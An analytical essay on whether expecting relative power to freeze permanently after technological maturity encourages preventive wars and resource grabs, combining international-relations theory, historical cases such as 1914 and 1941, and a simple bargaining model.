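# Whether expecting power to freeze permanently encourages grabs and preventive attacks

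## Technological maturity and the last chance to change relative power

Technology may one day stop advancing because civilisation has discovered nearly everything useful. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the relative power of states and other groups could then also stop changing for a very long time. A party that expects its position to become permanent may want to improve it first, by taking resources or attacking a rival. Scholars of international relations have long studied a milder form of this problem, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later.

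Suppose there are two rival states, East and West. East has 60 percent of their combined wealth and military strength, and West has 40. Both governments expect to keep permanently whatever they hold in ten years, and on present trends East's share will have grown to 70 percent by then. There is also a large stock of unclaimed resources, such as the minerals of the inner solar system. What should each state do now?

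In an ordinary rivalry, West could tolerate a bad decade because trends reverse and new inventions might help it catch up. But if the division will become permanent in ten years, West has to decide whether it can accept 30 percent forever. If it can't, it might attack while it still has 40 percent, claim the unowned minerals before East does, or press East for a deal. East would gain most from ten quiet years, but it can see West's position too, so it has to consider whether West will attack and whether to attack first. Both also have some reason to claim the minerals quickly, even if neither wants a war.

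### Maturity, freeze and lock-in

Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which civilisation has discovered nearly every useful technology, so that capabilities level off. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill says this would end one source of upheaval, since no new invention could then overturn the existing order. He expects change to slow well before that point, as fewer possible inventions remain. The sharp ten-year date in the case of East and West is therefore a simplification.

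A freeze is a lasting end to changes in the relative power or holdings of rival parties. East and West could both keep getting richer during a freeze, as long as they did so at the same pace. Technological maturity alone doesn't bring a freeze, because two states with identical and unimprovable weapons can still fight, trade or merge. To get from maturity to lasting stability between rivals, MacAskill adds a further condition, either a single dominant power or a strong and durable advantage for defenders.

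A related idea is lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. MacAskill's essay quotes this definition with approval. The paper does not define lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change, because what is possible depends on whose options one counts. For example, a dictator who could give up power at any moment but never will has still locked in their rule.

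Lock-in can come before the freeze, and West's last real chance to change the outcome ends with the lock-in. Suppose that in year six East builds a lead in arms production so large that any informed observer can tell it will end up with 90 percent. Shares keep moving until year ten, but the lock-in happened in year six. MacAskill describes a political version of this under the name "lock-in escape velocity". A government secures itself for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. The point of no return can then come well before anyone has the means to entrench a regime permanently. So a party that reasons carefully would plan around the date of lock-in rather than the date of maturity, and it may have only a vague idea when lock-in will happen. That seems likely to make a nervous government act earlier than the expected date of maturity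 would suggest.

### Attacks and grabs

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, similarly defines preventive war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. A party makes a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to attack. If West bombs East's factories in year three to keep East from reaching 70 percent, the attack is preventive, even if East has no plans to attack. If East sees West's bombers being fuelled and strikes that night, the attack is preemptive.

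Writers on the subject sometimes confuse preventive and preemptive attacks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops superintelligence, but an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining strength it does not yet have is preventive. The distinction matters because an expected freeze creates the preventive motive directly and the preemptive one only indirectly. East has a reason to preempt only if it thinks that West, worried about the future, is about to attack.

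A grab means taking unclaimed or weakly held resources to improve one's standing, without necessarily attacking anyone. *How to make the future better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a single country or company seizing the unowned resources of the solar system. Doing so could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, with perhaps a billion times more energy. A grab can be much easier than an attack, since there may be nobody in place to resist it. The motive for a grab also doesn't depend on decline, since East, which is ahead and gaining, has as much use for the minerals as West does.

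Defence dominance means that holding territory or resources takes much less effort than taking them. A weaker party can then keep what it has against a stronger one, so the first division of anything unclaimed may last indefinitely.

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer some deal to war, but the deal fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) traced preventive war between rational states to this problem rather than to uneven growth in power as such.

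### The argument in five premises

With these terms, the case for expecting trouble before a freeze comes to this:

1. The relative standing of rival parties will freeze.
2. The parties expect this.
3. They can still change their standing before it happens.
4. The gain from changing it exceeds the cost and the risk.
5. No reliable agreement offers them more.

A strong incentive to attack or to grab power requires all five, which is easiest to see by removing them one at a time.

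Without the first premise, West is in an ordinary rivalry, where falling behind for a decade does not mean falling behind permanently. The main reason to expect a freeze is that the forces that broke up past orders, such as new weapons and the deaths of rulers, might stop operating. This reasoning could be wrong. But West acts on what it believes, so a false expectation of a freeze would push it in the same direction as a true one, even though the strong incentive it perceived would not exist.

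Such mistakes look common in the milder, historical version of the problem. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that large windows of opportunity and vulnerability are rare, but that governments often exaggerate them and adopt dangerous policies in response. Governments can also make the opposite mistake and fail to believe in a freeze that is coming, in which case it gives them no reason to act. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect something like this with superintelligent AI, which policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss as science fiction.

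The third premise, that whatever will make standing permanent is not doing so already, is in tension with the first. Suppose defence dominance will preserve the final division between East and West. If it exists today, West can't take East's territory today either, so an attack gains nothing. But either side can still grab the minerals, because nobody is defending them yet. Early defence dominance thus removes much of the reason to attack but leaves the reason to grab in place, or even strengthens it, since whoever gets there first can stay. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal for governing space settlement, likewise argues that even if each star system could defend itself easily, a free-for-all could push parties to burn through resources in a race to claim more systems.

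The fourth premise is the one that relies on permanence, as some invented figures show. Suppose a province yields 1 unit of value a year and taking it would cost West 15 units. If West expects to lose the province again after ten years, it would get back at most 10 units, less than it spent. If West will keep the province forever, it would recover the 15 units in fifteen years and gain from then on. The result also depends on how much West discounts the future. At 3 percent a year, the permanent province is worth about 33 units today, but at 10 percent it is worth only 10, so West would leave it alone.

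That case for attacking assumes certain success. Success is rarely certain, and the losses from a defeat just before a freeze are permanent too. If a failed attack would lose West one of its own provinces, of equal value, then at even odds the expected gain and loss cancel out, leaving West with the cost of the war. At the 3 percent discount rate, West would need a nearly three in four chance of success to break even. Permanence therefore increases both the value of winning and the harm from losing, and doesn't by itself favour attacking.

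This calculation compares attacking with a steady status quo, but West's share is falling, so the comparison should also include what West would lose by waiting. According to Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the strength of the preventive motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how inferior it expects to become, and how likely it thinks a later war is. If power froze because defences were strong, a later war would be unlikely. West would face a permanently smaller share, but not the prospect of an invasion it could no longer resist, and fear of such an invasion does the most to make fighting now look prudent. If power froze because East was dominant, West would face both the smaller share and the prospect of invasion.

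The fifth premise is needed because even a war that leaves the attacker better off is wasteful. Fearon points out that fighting destroys something whoever wins, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to it. Explaining a war therefore requires identifying what stops them from reaching that settlement. East would presumably rather give up a few points of its future share than be bombed in year three. West can keep what East hands over before the freeze, provided West can defend it. But if East promises to hand over something afterwards, West has to rely on East's word at a time when West can no longer do much about a breach. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large and rapid shifts in power are what typically wreck such bargains, in both preventive wars and preemptive attacks. The race for the minerals has the same structure. A treaty dividing them in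 advance would spare both sides the waste of rushing, if each could trust the other to stay on its side of the line.

How often the fifth premise would hold is one of the less settled parts of the argument. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its rivals after gaining a decisive lead in AI. It concludes that a rival that is very confident of being trampled would be hard to convince, but that reassurance might keep less certain rivals below the level of alarm at which they would start a preventive conflict. The technology that brings the freeze might also help make such promises credible. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that advanced AI might let people make strongly binding commitments of unlimited length. That would help East and West only if the means of binding themselves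 arrived, and both trusted it, before the chance to act ran out.

Even if all five premises hold, they give states an incentive to fight, but it doesn't follow that war will happen. Levy treats the preventive motive as a step between a shift in power and war, so a state can have the motive and never fight. Rendall and colleagues note that states which feared a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war in the past, but they give reasons to doubt that states would do so over AI. Besides official disbelief, they point out that a strike might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, which weakens the third premise, and that the leading rivals have nuclear weapons, which weakens the fourth. Still, they think a government that could plainly see its rival's AI improving itself at great speed might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

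Leaders also start wars without any of this reasoning. Fearon sets aside leaders who misjudge how much damage a war will do and leaders who leave their soldiers and citizens to suffer it. Either kind of leader, in charge of West, might attack in year three even if all five premises were false.

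## Closing windows as a cause of war, in theory and in the historical record

Many states have expected to lose ground to a rival and had limited time to prevent it, though none has yet faced a permanent freeze. Some attacked, while others in much the same position did nothing. Comparing the two groups is the best historical guide to what East and West might do.

### How a closing window can lead to war

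Van Evera distinguishes a window of opportunity, in which a state is losing its chance to attack successfully, from a window of vulnerability, in which it is losing its ability to defend itself. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both. Windows also differ in length. Economic growth and arms programmes shift power over years, while an army that mobilises faster than its rival may have an advantage for only a few weeks. Windows can also have diplomatic causes, such as a war elsewhere that ties down a rival's allies.

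Japan in 1941 faced nearly all of these at once. Its navy was briefly stronger than the American fleet in the Pacific, but American shipyards would reverse that between 1942 and 1944. The war in Europe had left British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia almost unprotected. In July the United States imposed an oil embargo, which left Japan with at most two years' supply. In September the chief of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, told colleagues that Japan had a chance of winning a war now but was getting weaker while its enemy got stronger.

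Levy calls this the logic of "better now than later". But the same forecast should make the rising side want peace, at least for now. So why should a shift in power make war more likely overall, rather than just changing who wants it?

Van Evera answers that windows also damage diplomacy. A declining state puts little value on a promise it will soon be too weak to enforce, which is the commitment problem again. General Hideki Tojo feared in 1941 that the United States would use an agreement to gain strength and then attack. A rising state has reason to hide its grievances until it is strong enough to press them. Early in German rearmament, Hitler kept professing his desire for peace, and Britain and France were slow to rearm. A rising state that expects a preventive attack may also strike first.

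A closing window can also make governments decide too quickly. The Japanese leaders who decided on war in 1941 set themselves a deadline of a few weeks, and the army chief of staff objected to a proposal for further analysis, saying they couldn't spare "four or five days to study". They apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win. Van Evera contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis. For the first three days, most of President Kennedy's advisers thought the case for an air strike compelling. They worked out the idea of a naval quarantine only on the fourth day, and took another week to see the potential of the pledge not to invade Cuba that ended the crisis. A government that believed its window was closing that week might have bombed Cuba before finding these alternatives.

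A state in a hurry can also present its rivals with a fait accompli, acting without diplomacy or warning and leaving them to accept the result or fight. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, calls this a halfway step to war, because the state that has acted can't retreat without losing face. He expects more of it when conquest is easy, since governments then care more about getting their share than about avoiding violence. Seizing unclaimed minerals before anyone objects would also be a fait accompli, although East might respond less violently than it would to losing a province.

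The ease of conquest also determines how much a shift in power matters. Suppose West now has twice East's forces in some region and will soon have half. If an attacker needs only a small advantage to win, West can conquer East now, but East will soon be able to conquer West. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, neither side can conquer the other before or after the shift, so West has no window for attack.

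The speed of a shift in power matters in Levy's account because leaders who don't know how far a rival will rise tend to judge by how fast it is rising. A rapid rise also leaves them less time to rearm or find allies. Even a small shift can prompt a preventive attack if it carries the rival over an important threshold, which is why Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

The political scientist Dale Copeland makes the bolder claim, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), that dominant military powers start major wars when they expect a steep decline. Levy explains in his account of the theory that the number of great powers matters too. When there are several rather than two, a declining state has a better chance of finding allies, and it also has to worry that a costly war would leave it exposed to a third power.

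Copeland's account implies that West is unlikely to attack, because it is already the weaker side. Levy agrees that weaker states rarely attack stronger rivals that are pulling further ahead. He treats Japan's 1941 attack on the United States, which had about ten times Japan's industrial power, as the important exception. West, with 40 percent to East's 60, would be in a much better position than Japan was, but an attack would still be unusual for a declining state that is already weaker than its rival.

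### Germany and its rivals in 1914

In 1914 Russia was expanding its army under a programme due for completion in 1917. According to Levy, German military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but they doubted whether they could still win a war against Russia and France together by 1917. Levy records that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". During the crisis of July 1914, after the assassination of the Austrian archduke, Moltke said that Germany would never again have so good an opportunity.

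The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was more cautious. In Van Evera's reading, he thought the window too small to justify choosing a war against Russia, France and Britain, but large enough to justify risking one to crush Serbia. German officials also saw the crisis as a test of Russian intentions. If Russia fought for Serbia, they reasoned, it would have fought Germany sooner or later, and it was better to find out while Germany was strong. This reasoning made risking war seem to have almost no downside, but it was flawed, because Russia's willingness to defend Serbia in 1914 did not mean it would have attacked Germany in 1917.

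Russian leaders knew about the German fears. One of their generals, Nicholas Janushkevich, later explained that Russia mobilised early because its leaders believed Germany wanted war before the Russian programme was complete. On 30 July Moltke argued that Russia's preparations left no more time for talks. Germany could mobilise about a month faster than Russia and would lose that advantage by waiting. A window that would have closed in three years had thus led to a second that would close in weeks. In early 1918 Bethmann agreed that the war had been "in a certain sense" preventive.

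Window theory has more trouble explaining Russia. A rising power should delay war, and Levy asks why Russian leaders were confrontational if they only had to wait until 1917. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, argues that all the great powers of continental Europe viewed 1914 as a favourable moment for war. They can't all have been declining relative to one another, and Snyder attributes their shared view to domestic politics and anxiety about alliances. For example, a government whose army is growing might still prefer to fight this year if it doubts that its ally would join in later. Levy replied to the article in an exchange of letters, *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy 2015), so the claim is not settled.

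Historians also disagree about how much Germany wanted the war. Fritz Fischer argued that domestic instability and the belief that time favoured Russia gave German leaders a strong drive to fight before 1917. Marc Trachtenberg criticises this thesis in an essay discussed on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international history. Copeland and another respondent there found his criticism interesting but flawed. The German statements are good evidence that leaders believed their window was closing, but weaker evidence that Germany would have stayed at peace otherwise. Levy says he knows of no war for which the preventive motive alone was a sufficient cause.

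### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Its leaders expected the monopoly to end, and some prominent people wanted to use it before it did. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, but the United States neither made that threat nor attacked.

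One reason is that the monopoly was less useful than it sounds. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and its planners expected Soviet armies to overrun much of western Europe if war came. Even in November 1950, General Omar Bradley thought the country might be in danger of losing a global war. American officials also misjudged the deadline. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, so the window closed when officials thought they had years left.

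Moral objections may have mattered as well. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* quotes President Truman calling preventive wars "weapons of dictators". It also cites NSC-68, a 1950 government strategy paper, which held that a preventive attack would be repugnant to many Americans. Truman had reason to say this in public whatever he privately thought. NSC-68 is better evidence because it was secret, but the passage is about what Americans would tolerate, not whether an attack would be wrong. Both statements were also made after the monopoly had ended.

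Self-interest may also discourage leaders from starting preventive wars. Levy points out that a leader who starts one bears the political consequences, whereas a leader who waits can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. This applies especially to elected leaders, although democracies do sometimes act on the preventive motive, as Israel did in 1956.

A few years later the United States had a second, better-documented window. Its military spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, which gave it a large but temporary lead over the Soviet Union. Van Evera, drawing on research by Trachtenberg, finds that American policy hardened as the balance improved. In 1950–51 the United States planned only a mild response to a Soviet attack on Berlin, but from 1952 it planned general war. In September 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether they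 had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best available moment.

Eisenhower didn't start a preventive war. Van Evera argues that American leaders expected their superiority to fade into parity, not inferiority, and had little fear for the country's independence. Soviet policy had softened after Stalin's death, a war would have been very costly, and allies would have disapproved. He concludes that this kind of window can lead a state to risk war but not to start one.

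### Do states jump through windows?

Richard Ned Lebow asked this question in the title of a 1984 article and was somewhat sceptical of the danger. Levy objects that Lebow mostly compared states that had a favourable balance of power, not states that feared losing it. The distinction matters because a state that expects to stay strong has no reason to hurry. In an earlier book on international crises, Lebow himself had found that expected decline was a major motive for several of the states that provoked them.

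But many states have watched a rival rise without going to war. Levy's examples include Britain, which let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States, which let the Soviet Union and then China acquire nuclear weapons. Van Evera argues that perhaps ten wars would not have started without a real or imagined window, but his list covers only wars, so it doesn't show how often windows closed without one. He acknowledges that a fuller test would compare periods and states with larger and smaller windows, but he did not attempt one because collecting the data would take a massive effort.

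Lemke (2003) attempted something closer to that test in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*. The study defined the preventive motive in measurable terms, checked how often it was present in pairs of states, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was common but had no consistent effect. If that is right, most states that have a reason to fight a rising rival do not do so.

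Governments act on the shifts in power they expect, but such tests usually use data on the shifts that happened. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) estimates those expectations with a statistical model of future power. It finds that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start one against it. This is what the theory predicts, and the result probably deserves more weight than Lemke's because the theory is about expected shifts. However, the finding is about changes in probability, so war may still be unlikely in these cases.

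Both sides of the debate still have trouble measuring shifts in power. Levy notes that the standard indicators of national power, such as the size of armies, economies and populations, miss many of the sudden changes that frightened governments. They would not reflect the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, which worried Japan before it attacked Russia in 1904.

*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) extends Lemke's study using pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. Its model also implies that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. The article's historical data test a different prediction, about interest on government debt, so this result has been shown only in the model. If it holds for real governments, a freeze could be dangerous even if they thought it improbable.

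### Bismarck's refusals

Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany, compared preventive war to committing suicide for fear of death. The comparison is most naturally read as a warning that the feared future might never come. For example, in 1875 the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, whose nephew held the same post in 1914, argued that France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877 and that waiting would cost another 100,000 German lives. Bismarck refused to attack, and the two countries stayed at peace until 1914.

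Bismarck's own reasons were different. Silverstone (2016) shows in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* that he shared the generals' fears about France and Russia and never disputed their confidence that Germany would win, but objected to what would follow a victory. Mere rumours of a German attack in 1875 had led the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, to explore an alliance with Russia against Germany. When the generals called for a winter attack on Russia in 1887, Bismarck refused. He warned that even after a successful war, Germany would be stuck between two defeated but potentially powerful states, with Russia wanting revenge.

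The war of 1914 supports part of this. Germany ended up fighting a coalition too strong for it. An essay on the History News Network argues that states that start wars generally run this risk, because starting a war is the worst possible signal of a state's intentions. The essay lists what Germany got instead of security, including defeat, political extremism, another war and decades of partition.

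In his wider survey, Van Evera judges that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that began them, and that their windows were either imaginary or too small to exploit. His examples include France in 1792 and 1870, the American Confederacy in 1861 and Japan in 1941. He also lists a few successes, such as Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Israel's on Egypt in 1967. Outcomes are an imperfect guide to whether these decisions were sound, since a reasonable gamble can fail and leaders could not know how waiting would have turned out. But the number of failures suggests that governments in decline overrate what a war can do for them.

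### When the window closes for good

Most declining states in history could hope to recover, which gave them a reason to wait. In the mid-1930s Britain expected the shift of power towards Germany to be temporary, and Levy calls this the critical factor behind appeasement. He therefore expects permanent shifts to trigger preventive war more often than temporary ones. Van Evera also thinks windows are less dangerous when a declining state can offset its losses by finding new allies or building up its economy. If power froze permanently, states could no longer recover in these ways.

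Some of the governments that attacked talked as if they faced a permanent change. In 1903 Japan's general staff warned that if the country let its opportunity slip, "it will never come again". Moltke took the same view in 1914. In 1941 Tojo feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years. People arguing for war have strong reason to exaggerate, so these statements may not show what they expected. Still, the statements suggest that claiming a change will be permanent is a persuasive argument for attacking, even when the claim is false.

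A real freeze would also weaken Bismarck's objection. Silverstone cites the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that the result of a war is never final, because the loser may see its defeat as a passing evil to be put right later. If West defeated East just before power froze, East might never turn the "potential strength" that worried Bismarck in a defeated enemy into enough actual strength for a war of revenge. A freeze would not protect West from a coalition that formed within weeks, though, and the events of 1875 show how quickly other states can start to unite against an attacker.

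A permanent freeze would also make short delays more valuable. Robert Gates, a former American defence secretary, opposed bombing Iran's nuclear sites partly because it would set the programme back by no more than one or two years. Levy argues more generally that a limited strike may not be worth the risk if the target can soon rebuild. But if West destroys factories that East needs two years to replace, and relative power freezes after one year, West keeps the benefit permanently. This works only if the freeze arrives on schedule. If the freeze depends on technology that the same factories were helping to develop, the strike might postpone it and give East time to recover.

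Even so, a state can lose ground permanently and still be able to defend itself. Eisenhower's United States expected its superiority to end and did not attack, in large part because it expected to remain secure afterwards. West would be in a similar position if strong defences caused the freeze, but its position would be closer to Japan's in 1941 if East's dominance caused it.

The danger in either case comes before the freeze, while shares are still moving. If East and West could fix them today at 60 and 40, West would have no further decline to prevent. Van Evera makes the same point about ordinary rivals, who can agree easily when the agreement itself freezes their relative power. He adds that such agreements are rarely possible, because diplomats usually can't control the forces shifting that power.

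## Why bargaining can fail before a permanent shift in power

Because war is wasteful, there should be some settlement that East and West both prefer to it. Suppose West has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 0.05 of the total to damage. West can then expect 0.55 from fighting and East 0.35. These add up to 0.9, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives West between 0.55 and 0.65.

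Governments may still fail to agree because, as Fearon points out, each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has reasons to conceal or exaggerate that strength. Just before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian belief without revealing the plans that made its chances better than Russia thought.

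Powell doubts that uncertainty about an opponent explains every war. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted, and decided to fight as it became more confident that nothing it could accept would satisfy him. In that case, better information made war more likely.

Another possible obstacle is that some things, such as a throne, can't be divided. Powell replies that two states could avoid fighting by drawing lots for the throne, with the same odds of winning as in a war, but neither can trust the other to accept a losing draw. He therefore treats indivisible prizes as a kind of commitment problem, which leaves lack of information and lack of trust as the two explanations for war between rational states. Expecting power to freeze mainly affects whether states can trust each other.

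### A model of the last bargain

Suppose East and West divide a prize worth 1 every year, such as the income from a disputed region. They expect their relative power to shift after this year and then never change again. West would win a war fought this year with probability p, and a war fought in any later year with the lower probability q. The winner keeps the whole prize permanently, but the war does lasting damage that costs West a and East b every year. Both sides care only about their average return, not risk.

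Both also value a payment next year at d times the same payment today, where the discount factor d is slightly below 1. With d = 0.99, this year gets 1 percent of the total weight and all later years together get 99 percent. With these weights, each of West's options can be expressed as an average value per year.

Fighting now is worth p − a to West. If West keeps the peace, East can give it at most the entire prize this year. In each later year West gets some share s. East may promise that s will be generous, but what West receives will depend on what each side could get by fighting. West would fight rather than accept less than q − a. East would fight rather than keep less than 1 − q − b, which leaves at most q + b for West. So s has to lie between q − a and q + b, and nothing East offers can prevent war if

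p − a > (1 − d) + d·s

The table gives results for d = 0.99 and a = b = 0.05. "Worst terms" means s is the lowest value West would tolerate after the shift, and "best terms" means it is the highest value East would tolerate.

| West's chance of winning | Fighting now | Peace on worst terms | Peace on best terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5545 | 0.6535 | Peace possible on any terms |
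| Falls from 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.4555 | 0.5545 | Depends on the later terms |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.3565 | 0.4555 | War |
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.2575 | 0.3565 | Depends on the later terms |

When West's chance of winning is going to fall from 0.6 to 0.4, West attacks even if it expects the best terms, because it expects 0.55 from fighting and only 0.4555 from those terms. East would much rather avoid this war, from which it expects only 0.35. If East could bind itself to give West 0.56 every year, it would keep 0.44 and both would gain. But once West's chance had fallen to 0.4, East could get 0.55 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.44. West knows this in advance, so it doesn't rely on the promise.

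The last row treats the original shares of East and West as their chances of winning. West's chance then falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the outcome depends on how hard East bargains after the freeze. West does better to attack now if East will leave it as little as possible, but does slightly better with peace if East will leave it 0.35 a year.

As the states become more patient and d approaches 1, this year's concession stops mattering. War is then unavoidable even on the best terms if the fall in West's chance of winning (p − q) exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting (a + b). Powell derives a general version of this rule, in which bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

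The worst terms are much more dangerous. If West expects East to leave it only q − a, then at d = 0.99 a fall of half a percentage point is enough to make war the better choice for West. Fearon's original model produces these terms because the rising state makes all the offers and never gives its rival more than it has to. A reputation for hard bargaining could therefore hurt East before the freeze by convincing West that it has nothing to gain from waiting.

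### What permanence adds

In the third row of the table, West loses something every year, but East can compensate it only once before the shift. At d = 0.99, the prize over all present and future years is worth 100 years' income today. Fighting is worth 55 to West, and its later shares under peace are worth at most 44.55. To keep the peace, East would have to give West 10.45 this year, more than ten times this year's entire prize. East would prefer that to war, since it would still have 45 rather than the 35 it expects from fighting, but it doesn't have 10.45 to give this year.

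East could buy West off on the best terms with all of this year's prize if the prize lasted five years, but not if it lasted six. At d = 0.999, which is closer to how a government might value a permanent settlement, East would have to give West about 100 times the yearly prize. A war by either side would still destroy as much as before, and East would still want to buy West off.

Whether bargaining fails depends a good deal on the assumed limit on what East can pay. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) note in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* that war need not follow in models of this kind if a state can borrow to pay more than one period's prize. But East is one of only two powers in the world, and it is hard to see who would lend it that much. East could instead hand over something lasting, such as a province, but that helps only if West can still hold the province after its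 chance of winning has fallen.

Strong defences would make that easier. Suppose the damage to East from attacking West after the freeze were 0.2 a year instead of 0.05. East would then accept West having a share of up to 0.6, and West could do better by waiting than by fighting. But if war also became more damaging to West, West would accept a smaller share. Strong defences therefore widen the range of divisions that could last, including some that are very bad for West.

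Another important assumption is that the damage from war lasts forever. In Fearon's version, each side loses a fixed amount once. If that amount is a full year's prize, it is equivalent to losing only 0.01 a year at d = 0.99, and a fall in West's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.57 is enough to make war better for West than even the best peace terms. With permanent damage of 0.05 a year on each side, the fall has to be more than 10 points. So a government that expects power to freeze should care a lot about which losses it could recover from. Factories that take twenty years to rebuild matter little compared with a division that lasts for millennia. The death of most of the population, or the loss of the state itself, would count in full because they are permanent.

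### What could still keep the peace

A slower decline gives East more time to compensate West. Suppose West's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 by one point a year over twenty years. East can keep the peace, but only by giving West the entire prize in each of those years and the best terms afterwards. If the same decline takes only ten years, even that offer is worth only about 0.503 to West, so West attacks. The more patient the two sides are, the slower the decline has to be for East to keep the peace. At d = 0.999, it would have to take about two hundred years.

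Advance notice of a sudden shift doesn't help in the same way. If West's chance stayed at 0.6 for twenty years and then dropped to 0.4, West could accept East's gifts for nineteen years and still prefer to attack in the twentieth.

States also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as high ground on a border. Giving up a little of these makes a state weaker when the next demand comes. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, the two sides still never fight if each concession shifts power only slightly, because the stronger side keeps its demands small enough for the other to accept. War can occur when a single concession shifts power sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. According to Powell, if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, it is certain only when a concession shifts the chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. The minerals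 of the inner solar system might be such a source of power, and one reason to divide them into small lots would be that no single lot would then determine which side was stronger.

A rising state whose growing strength frightens a rival can also offer to give some of that strength up. In the model in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011), two states bargain over both territory and military resources in each of two periods. They never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state can hand over enough resources to make its promises believable.

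In the example where West's chance was going to fall to 0.4, East could limit its build-up so that the chance fell only to 0.5. On the best terms, peace would then be worth slightly more to West than war. East would give up half of its expected gain in military strength, but it would end up with about 0.45 a year, compared with 0.35 from war. If West expected harsher terms, East would have to give up more of that gain, and on the worst terms nearly all of it.

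Chadefaux finds many real bargains over power. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, before they could strengthen its position, and India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002. Such steps don't always prevent war. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, but the two countries were at war within days. Chadefaux notes that these bargains can fail when they affect a third state, when domestic politics interferes, or when one side cares more about the future than the other. His main result also assumes that the sources of power have no other use. That may be true of missiles, but a state could hardly give up part of its economy without becoming poorer as well as weaker.

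Bargaining can also fail when West cannot see what East is doing. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs, which argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment and rarely from economic growth. If West could observe every such investment, East would expect a preventive attack in response and would not invest. War therefore requires some uncertainty about what East has decided. On this account, inspections could do much to prevent war before a freeze if the expected shift came from weapons programmes. They would help less if it came from East's faster economic growth, which West could already observe and might still fear.

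Power can also shift inside a state. Powell describes a government that expects a victory to help it stay in office. If its domestic rivals can't credibly promise to look after it once they take over, the government may choose a war that leaves the country worse off. The temptation grows with the value of holding office. If West's rulers believed that whoever governed at the time of the freeze would govern permanently, they might turn down a settlement that was good for West but likely to cost them the next election.

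A settlement that survived until the freeze would be unusually secure. In the model, West's chance of winning stays at q from then on, and in every later year some division exists that both sides prefer to fighting. Ordinary rivals never reach that point because power can shift between them again. If West might recover in thirty years, East would have its own reason to attack in year twenty-nine, and a deal that satisfied both today could fail then. Permanence removes these later crises but makes the one before the freeze harder to settle.

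### Why a longer future can make conflict likelier

The model so far gives only the declining side a reason to attack. It also conflicts with a familiar result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating today but both do better if neither cheats. In that game, a longer future makes cooperation easier because each side can punish the other's cheating later.

Fearon explains why this doesn't carry over to a conflict in which one side may eliminate the other. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim can't retaliate, so it makes no difference how long the two would otherwise have kept meeting.

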